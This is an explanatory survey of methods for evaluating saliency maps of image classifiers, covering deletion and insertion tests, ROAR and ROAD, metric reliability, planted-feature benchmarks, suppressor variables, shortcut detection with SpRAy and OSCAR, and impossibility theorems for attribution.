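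"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" reports the best scores for its own method, RISE, on ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network. RISE multiplies the photograph by thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability that the network gives to the masked photograph. Its deletion area was 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion with a sliding window. The insertion areas, in the same order, were 0.727, 0.677 and 0.662. RISE may benefit from darkening pixels to zero, as the deletion test does, although occlusion also covers parts of the image and came last.

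Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that both tests use only the order of the attributions. Three pixels with attributions of 9, 1 and 0.5 would get the same score if their attributions were 3, 2 and 1, although the first heat map would show a single bright spot and the second a gradual decline.

The two tests can also reward different maps. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, because a spread-out map restores more of the secondary evidence as the image is rebuilt. In the ImageNet results of *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score (0.50, against 0.28 for LRP), while LRP tied for the best deletion score (0.014, against 0.044 for RISE).

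### Missing evidence or an unfamiliar picture

The warning by Sundararajan and colleagues applies to the deletion curve, where the probability may fall only because the damaged photograph is unlike the training data. Comparing the map's deletion order with a random order only partly solves this, because one order may leave a solid black patch and the other thousands of scattered dots, which may be even less like the training data.

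In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed for the task, so the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

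Hooker and colleagues' remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), builds retraining into the test. The experimenter makes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. If the map is good, deleting these pixels should remove the information that the new network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better map. Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species), training five networks for every combination. As controls they used random order and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

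| Ranking used to remove 90% of the pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact images) | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random order | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
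| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random order. Hooker and colleagues state that this held at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation did slightly better than random order on all three datasets when 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad, here the average of 15 maps, was no improvement. On Food 101, accuracy was still 83.1% after the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, barely below the accuracy on intact images. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, clearly beat random order.

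Part of the poor result comes from the treatment of signs. Ranking pixels by signed attribution puts large negative values last, so the pixels that remain after 90% have been deleted are those with the most negative attributions, and the network may be very sensitive to them. Squaring the attributions of a single map removes this problem, and it made all three basic methods perform slightly better than random order. Squaring does not explain the much larger gains of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

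### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR scores a map by the accuracy of newly trained networks, rather than the network the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that the score therefore indicates more about how well a method finds the dataset's key features than about the particular network. Suppose a network classifying the COVID-19 radiographs relies entirely on the hospital's tag, and a faithful map highlights the tag. With the tag removed, a new network can learn to use the lungs instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the faithful map gets a poor score.

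Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were still very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative or redundant. Hooker and colleagues expect redundancy to show up as a sudden drop in accuracy once the last copy of the information is removed. For the radiographs, that drop would come only after the lungs had also been removed, following the map's ranking.

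Their validation on artificial data has a related weakness. Each example has 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are random and the label is positive when $z > 0$. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain $z$. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, which they regard as the worst possible order. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell quickly, as if this order were a good one. With retraining, accuracy held until those twelve had gone, and they took this as the correct verdict.

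But the original classifier uses all 16 features. Its least-squares weights are approximately proportional to

$$a - \frac{a^\top d}{d^\top d}\, d$$

which is generally nonzero even where $a$ is zero. The classifier uses the twelve extra features to cancel the shared noise $\eta$, and it makes errors when they disappear because the noise is no longer cancelled. A retrained classifier can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. ROAR thus correctly identifies which features contain information about the label, but this is a different matter from what the original classifier's output depends on.

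### Class information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also introduces a source of error, because the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentioned this possibility. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out its consequences and measured the size of the effect.

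Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the image after the experimenter has filled the holes. Mutual information, written $I$, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Rong and colleagues split the information that a retrained network can use into three parts:

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The first part is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third offsets the second if the filled image does not reveal where the holes were.

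In one example, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Suppose the background is plain, both positions are equally likely, and a perfect map removes exactly the object. If the fill is black, the pixel values add nothing once the mask is known, so the first part is 0. The mask reveals the side, so the second part is 1 bit. The filled image shows the mask completely, so the third part, which is subtracted, is 0. The total is 1 bit, so a retrained network can identify the side every time even though the object is gone, and ROAR would give this perfect map the worst possible score. If the fill matches the background exactly, the third part becomes 1 bit and the total is correctly 0.

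To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks for images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against about 85% for a network that saw the full images. This casts doubt on ROAR's comparison with random order. A gradient map may lose only because its mask can contain a lot of class information, while a random mask contains none.

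ROAD (RemOve And Debias) fills in the deleted pixels so that a network cannot easily detect them. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact linear relationship to their neighbours.

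Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first. A good map should lower accuracy quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so the two rankings should be similar. Their rank correlation was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and retraining, and rose to 0.61 with the new fill. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. ROAD therefore omits retraining, which cut the computing time for one saliency method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Without retraining, the test also evaluates the same network that the map explains.

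The choice of fill changed which method ranked best. Among integrated gradients and its three averaged versions, the SmoothGrad version was worst when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and replaced with the fixed colour. With the new fill, it was best in both deletion orders, while the squared and variance versions came third and fourth. Hooker and colleagues had found nearly the reverse ranking, though on larger photographs.

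### How reliable the metrics are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied methods from psychological testing to the metrics themselves. They treated each image as an examiner who grades the saliency methods, and asked whether different examiners rank the methods in the same order. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

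where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on that dataset. Two metrics measured the average fall in class probability as pixels were removed one by one, the first starting with the most relevant pixels and the second with the least relevant. The third metric, faithfulness, measured the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the change in output when only that pixel was changed. Each metric was computed with pixels replaced by the average colour and again with random colours. The table shows alpha for the four saliency methods, excluding the edge detector,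 with 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed for the first two metrics.

| Metric | Alpha, average colour | Alpha, random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The edge detector ranked low on almost every image, so including it raised the highest value to 0.48. Even then, the disagreement between images was about half of what chance would produce.

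When alpha is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image. The metric may still be correct, since one method might be more faithful for frogs and another for ships.

The correlations between metrics are a more serious problem. Across images, the single-pixel metric correlated with the most-relevant-first metric at 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. The two removal orders correlated with each other at 0.11 to 0.77. A good map should cause a large fall in one order and a small fall in the other, so a positive correlation between them is a sign that they conflict. It probably arises because the classifier quickly stops recognizing some images whichever pixels are removed first.

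The average rankings conflicted too. Gradient times input ranked best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first and replaced with the average colour. It ranked worst when the least relevant pixels were deleted first, while the edge detector, which does not use the network, was among the best. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and painting those areas with the average colour removes little that a classifier can use. Tomsett and colleagues note that their results come from one network and one dataset, and present them as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable.

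### Adversarial values and attention masks

More recent studies look for a better way to remove a pixel. ROAD's averages can reconstruct part of the evidence from the neighbouring pixels, while zeros create unfamiliar images. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, take replacement values from an adversarial copy of the image, which is a slightly altered copy that misleads the network. They compute this copy $x^{\text{adv}}$ in ten steps, each of which increases the network's classification loss while staying within a fixed distance of the original. They choose the distance so that the full adversarial copy reduces accuracy to about chance. The masked image is

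$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $M$ is 1 at the selected pixels.

For images, Hsieh and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on ImageNet, brain MRI scans and a dataset of cat and dog breeds. They removed 5 to 50% of the pixels. The table shows the average fall in accuracy when the most relevant pixels are removed first, as a fraction of the fall when all pixels are replaced (higher is better).

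| Map | Adversarial values | Interpolation, as in ROAD | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.728 | 0.798 | 0.758 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.724 | 0.800 | 0.762 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.672 | 0.702 | 0.843 |
| Gradient | 0.667 | 0.713 | 0.826 |
| Random order | 0.527 | 0.535 | 0.763 |

When the deleted pixels are replaced with zeros, integrated gradients performs best and Grad-CAM is no better than random order. When they are replaced with adversarial or interpolated values, Grad-CAM and its variant perform best. The ranking with zeros also depends on the score used. If the score is the gap in accuracy between the two removal orders, Grad-CAM beats integrated gradients by 0.555 to 0.394. The rank correlation between the two orders, computed separately for each network and dataset, ranged from −0.62 to 0.36 with zeros and from 0.48 to 0.70 with adversarial values. Interpolation did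 best on ImageNet, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, but its correlation fell to −0.02 for one network on the brain scans.

Hsieh and colleagues also checked that a random ranking produces no gap between the two orders. Adversarial values and zeros both passed, with gaps of 0.000 and −0.001. For images, this check therefore does not detect the bias that makes zeros rank the methods inconsistently. The margins between the leading maps are also small. With adversarial values, Smooth Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM by 0.004, while the standard deviation across datasets and networks is about 0.06.

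Adversarial replacement differs from removal. It changes a pixel slightly in a direction chosen to harm the network's prediction, so it measures where the network is vulnerable. A pixel could be important in that sense even if removing it would make no difference.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) used a transformer, which divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them through a mechanism called attention. This let them remove a patch by blocking attention to it, without inserting an artificial colour. Their network classified breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They evaluated seven saliency methods on 116 test samples, comparing attention masking with replacement by black, white or the darkest value in each scan.

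Replacing the deleted pixels with black made the test almost useless, because the deletion areas of the class-specific methods ranged from 0.346 to 0.358 and random order scored 0.355. With attention masking, the methods ranged from 0.336 to 0.417 and random order scored 0.512. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention weights across layers, were the best two methods under all four replacements, but their order changed. They tied at 0.336 with attention masking. Gradient Attention Rollout did better when only the first 30% of removals counted (0.110 against 0.117), and Grad-CAM did better on insertion (0.637 against 0.621). Most of these differences are well within the confidence intervals.

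Much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from explaining one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Raw attention maps are the same for every class, so comparing them with Grad-CAM partly measures the effect of targeting one class. The network's overall accuracy was only 57%, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate networks.

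### Contrasts between classes and overlap with boxes

The deletion test follows the probability of one class, but a user may want to know why the network chose "sports car" over "convertible". Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, propose four metrics for contrasts of this kind and for groups of classes such as "dog", and apply them to ten saliency methods, four architectures and three datasets. The first metric takes a map that is meant to show why the network preferred class $B$ to class $A$. It blacks out the top fraction $\alpha$ of the pixels, from 10 to 90%, and computes

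$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the probabilities of the two classes and AUC is the area under the curve. Suppose "sports car" ($B$) starts at 0.7 and "convertible" ($A$) at 0.2, a difference of −0.5. If blacking out the roof changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.4, the difference becomes 0.1, and the roof was indeed what separated the classes. But blacking out the whole car might reduce both probabilities to 0.05, which also raises the difference, to 0. An improvement up to zero can therefore mean simply that the evidence for both classes has gone.

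Elisha and colleagues report that blur, noise and other fills produced the same trends as black pixels, unlike in the breast MRI results. Sensitivity to the fill therefore varies between experiments.

In hospitals, reviewers often judge a map by how much it overlaps with the abnormality. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined this practice in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* They used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs on which radiologists have drawn boxes around 14 kinds of finding. They made 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three networks and compared them with boxes on which at least two of three radiologists agreed. Even for correct predictions, the best score for the share of attribution inside the boxes was 0.153.

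When a network named the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than expected by chance, with an excess of 9.8%. For one network, the transformer Swin-B, 51.4% of the missed findings were "attentive" misses, in which the map highlighted the abnormality that the network failed to report. These included every missed case of an enlarged heart. A reviewer who trusts a prediction because the map covers an abnormality would be misled in such cases. As with the bounding boxes on ImageNet, the overlap scores alone do not measure faithfulness.

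### No common ranking

Different metrics still rank different saliency methods as most faithful. Smooth maps such as Grad-CAM's often score better than pixel-level gradient maps, which is the closest the metrics come to a common result. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found this when it repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM took out useful information much earlier. But smoothing alone brought the map from the paper's own method to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD.

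One explanation is that neighbouring pixels in photographs carry much of the same information. Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 between adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10. If a test deletes scattered pixels, the network can recover much of the lost information from their neighbours, but it cannot do so for the interior of a large hole. Smoothing a map makes its top-ranked pixels form larger patches, so its score can improve even if the original map described the network's dependence on single pixels more accurately.

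Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments across methods and metrics that existing evaluations do not compare saliency methods fairly or meaningfully, because each rests on implicit assumptions. Researchers still use these evaluations because no replacement has been accepted. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, describe metrics that alter the image as imperfect but still report deletion and insertion scores for a new variant of Grad-CAM, along with localisation scores and a weight-randomisation test. To decide which of the conflicting rankings is right, an experimenter would need images whose correct map is known in advance.

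## Classifiers whose evidence was planted by the experimenter

An experimenter can know the correct saliency map in advance by controlling what evidence the training images contain. The experimenter adds a feature, such as a watermark, so that it predicts the label, trains a network on the altered images, and confirms that the network's output depends on the feature. A faithful saliency map of this network should then highlight the feature. Confirming the dependence is the difficult part, because the network may have learned to use something else instead.

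### Captions on photographs

For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the correct class. In others, random words replaced some or all of the correct captions. They trained four networks on different versions and measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions. All four remained accurate on cabs, so Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks relied mainly on the image for that class. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the image and others on the caption.

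Fifty people recruited online then judged what the saliency maps conveyed. Each person saw maps of one network, trained with either correct captions or entirely random ones. In each of six tasks, they looked at four photographs with saliency maps made by integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They correctly identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

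The experiment tests the maps and their readers together, so a reader might notice the sharp outlines of the letters even when the map places most of its attribution on the cab. The reference answer is also approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. High accuracy without captions shows that the network doesn't need them, but the word "cab" could still raise the score when it is present.

TCAV, the paper's own method, agreed closely with the classifiers' accuracy on images without captions. The user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV finds the direction in one layer's activations that separates them from random images. It then computes the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. This gives one number for the whole class, but the user has to think of the concept first.

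### Labels that only the planted feature predicts

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) removed the ambiguity by changing the labels as well as the images. In a two-class task, they kept each image's label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, then added the planted feature to every image whose new label was positive. A network that ignores the feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ this is 50%, so a network that classifies 95% of 200 test images correctly must be using the feature. A network that ignored it would have a probability below $10^{-43}$ of reaching that score.

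The images were photographs of easily confused bird species, and the planted features were a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noise. Of the 100 networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, 70% exceeded 95% accuracy. For these networks they computed the share of absolute attribution that fell inside the region $F$ where the feature could appear:

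$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The region has to cover every place where any planted feature could appear, because a missing feature is also evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class from the empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including the one by Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, for overlooking this and potentially rejecting correct maps.

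The share of attribution inside the region should be close to 1 however small the region is. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs for copies of the image with some patches hidden. SHAP estimates how much each pixel adds to the score, averaged over the possible orders of adding the pixels. SHAP did best. On average, 69% of its attribution fell inside regions that covered 40% of the image. At those averages, a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside.

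The maps usually located a watermark better when it was present than when its absence decided the class. As a network became more accurate during training, it must have relied more on the planted feature, but only SHAP's maps of the watermark showed this increase consistently. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, although users most need help finding features they would overlook. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before any real analysis, in which developers train a network that has to use a known feature and check whether their saliency method finds it.

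### Pixels that help without predicting the label

Zhou and colleagues count all attribution outside the region as an error, which is too strict for some of their planted features, such as the darkened centre. A photograph taken at dusk may also have a dark centre, so a good network would compare the centre with the edges. Its output would then depend on the edges, even though they contain no information about the label on their own.

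Statisticians call a variable of this kind a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss the problem using examples that Haufe and others introduced in 2014. The simplest version has two pixels,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

where the signal $s$ determines the label and the disturbance $d$, such as the lighting, is independent of it. The best model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the weights, 1 and −1, suggest that both pixels contribute equally, although the second contains only the disturbance.

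Suppose $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, so that the image is (4, 3) and the output is 1. The gradient map is (1, −1). Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give (4, −3), as does occlusion to zero. All three methods mark pixel 2, which is correct if the intervention changes that pixel alone, because setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 4. But if the intervention is a change in the lighting, both pixels change by the same amount and the output stays at 1. Adding the signed values of the gradient map predicts this correctly, but a heat map of absolute values hides the cancellation.

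A suppressor can even receive more weight than the informative pixel. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the label shifts only pixel 1, and both pixels contain noise with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear model then has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio is −1.01.

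Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should give nonzero attribution only to features statistically associated with the label. They argue that people tacitly assume this condition holds when they use maps to check a model against expert knowledge or to discover new associations. The gradient, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all violate it. For example, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and a doctor who sees a high attribution for age could wrongly conclude that age predicts the disease.

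However, a method that met this condition would be unfaithful to the two-pixel model, because it would assign zero to a pixel that affects the output. Whether an attribution on a suppressor is an error therefore depends on whether the user wants to learn about the data or the network. Even when the user wants to learn about the data, the correct value is often unclear. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses linear data and acknowledges that real suppressors are rarely perfectly uncorrelated with the label. If a suppressor contains a little of the signal, its importance should not be zero, but the theory does not determine the correct value. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the tests to non-linear problems, using images in which the positions of planted tetrominoes (the shapes from Tetris) define the correct map.

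### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

In all these benchmarks the experimenter knows where to look, but an engineer inspecting a new network usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background as shortcuts, each of which appeared with only one class. The datasets were hand radiographs labelled by bone age, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

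To confirm that a network used a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the network had not assigned to the shortcut's class and measured what share moved into that class. They called a network "spurious" if the share exceeded 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every shortcut and class. They then compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation tests. The table gives the results for the tag on hand radiographs.

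| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight a visible tag when the network uses it. They also highlight the tag, only somewhat less, when the network does not use it. For dog photographs, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag better than the spurious network's, at 0.76 against 0.71. Some of the normal network's attribution to the tag may be correct, since a tag can change a class's score without changing the predicted class, and a network in which this happens still counts as normal.

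The third row represents a user who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the shortcut to this user. This is clear for guided backpropagation, because its maps for the two networks look alike. The other methods' maps differ between the two networks, but a user with one network has no normal network for comparison, and the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much. Every method did poorly with the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew what to look for.

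A study tested whether people could use the explanations. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the spurious network, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the experimenters had warned the participants about possible shortcuts. Only the group that received both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

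*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. The two positions are compatible if maps contain information about a shortcut that a person looking at a few of them would miss.

### Pooling maps over a dataset

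Saliency maps have revealed some real shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers for a public collection of 9,963 photographs: a neural network and a classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well. For some horse photographs, LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. That corner contained a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures and which nobody had noticed before.

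Lapuschkin and colleagues then confirmed the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network. Adding the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

They had found the tag by looking at individual maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Their second method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), sorts the maps automatically.

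1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class and shrink the maps to a common size.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, which produces a graph.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. A graph with $k$ separate groups has $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero, so $k$ small eigenvalues followed by a jump indicate $k$ nearly separate groups.
4. Show a person examples from each group.

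For the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups: horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly from the padding that the software added to make pictures square. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

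Grouping maps in this way preserves information that averaging loses. Suppose that all the attribution lies on the tag in 20 of 100 horse photographs and on the horse in the other 80. The average map would assign 20% of the attribution to the tag's corner, just as it would if the network drew a fifth of its evidence from that corner in every photograph. Clustering distinguishes these cases, and the group sizes show how common each strategy is. The result is partly a global explanation, but a person still has to work out what the maps in a group have in common, and maps of the same object in different positions may end up in different groups.

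*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) tested SpRAy on coloured MNIST digits with planted evidence. The saliency maps of networks that had learned the artefact split clearly into groups.

Inspection fails if people cannot see the shortcut. For example, networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed OSCAR for such cases in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. It compares three networks: the one under test, a reference network trained on data in which the label and the sensitive attribute are balanced, and a network trained to predict the attribute itself. For each network, OSCAR divides every test image's map into regions, ranks the regions by mean attribution, and takes each region's median rank over the test set.

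If the tested network uses the attribute as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network. Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three networks may look at the middle of the image. OSCAR removes this part with a partial correlation,

$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

where $T$ is the tested network, $A$ the attribute network and $B$ the balanced one. If $T$ and $A$ each correlate with $B$ at 0.5 and with each other at 0.25, the partial correlation is 0, so $B$ accounts for all of their similarity. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, it is 0.73.

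Achara and colleagues planted strong associations in three datasets. The training set of face photographs contained 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who were not blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. In the other two datasets, sex was associated with lung fluid in chest radiographs and with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. With Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more examples of the rare combinations, the correlation fell towards zero for the radiographs and became negative for the faces, while accuracy rose in the group with the lowest accuracy.

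This graded response is stronger evidence than a single high correlation. It also distinguishes a network that uses an attribute from one that only encodes it. On the faces, a simple classifier could predict gender from the activations of the biased and balanced networks almost equally well, with scores of 0.982 and 0.972 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weakening the regions that OSCAR identified reduced the differences in accuracy between groups.

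OSCAR applies to fewer cases than SpRAy. The user has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it, and the images must be roughly aligned so that a region means the same thing in each of them. The median can also hide a shortcut that occurs in only a minority of images. A tag that ranks first in 20 of 100 photographs and last in the other 80 has a median rank of last. OSCAR also calculates significance by shuffling the regions as if they were independent. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so neighbouring regions have similar scores and the p-values are probably too small.

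### Behaviour that attributions cannot determine

Better benchmarks and pooled maps cannot recover information that an attribution does not contain. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that attributions from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, may reveal nothing about how a model responds to changes near a given image. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the same attribution as if its function were the whole model.

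The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a black image usually does. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet.

Two functions of one pixel illustrate the proof. Let the pixel's brightness be 0.5 and the baseline 0, and consider

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = x, \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{if } x \le 0.4 \\ 1 - x & \text{if } x > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

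Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the image, so any complete method gives the pixel an attribution of 0.5 in both cases. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a pair like this exists for any two local behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user applies some rule to the attributions to decide between the two behaviours. The rule's specificity is its worst-case probability of being right when the first behaviour holds, and its sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

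$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both.

Under this theorem, a positive attribution does not guarantee that the output will rise with the feature, and a zero attribution does not guarantee that the output does not depend on it. Integrated gradients may still work for many trained networks, because the worst case may never arise in training. The theorem does not cover the gradient, which is not complete. The gradient distinguishes $f_{\text{up}}$ from $f_{\text{down}}$, with values of 1 and −1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects local sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough. If the model is known to be linear, all the usual methods succeed.

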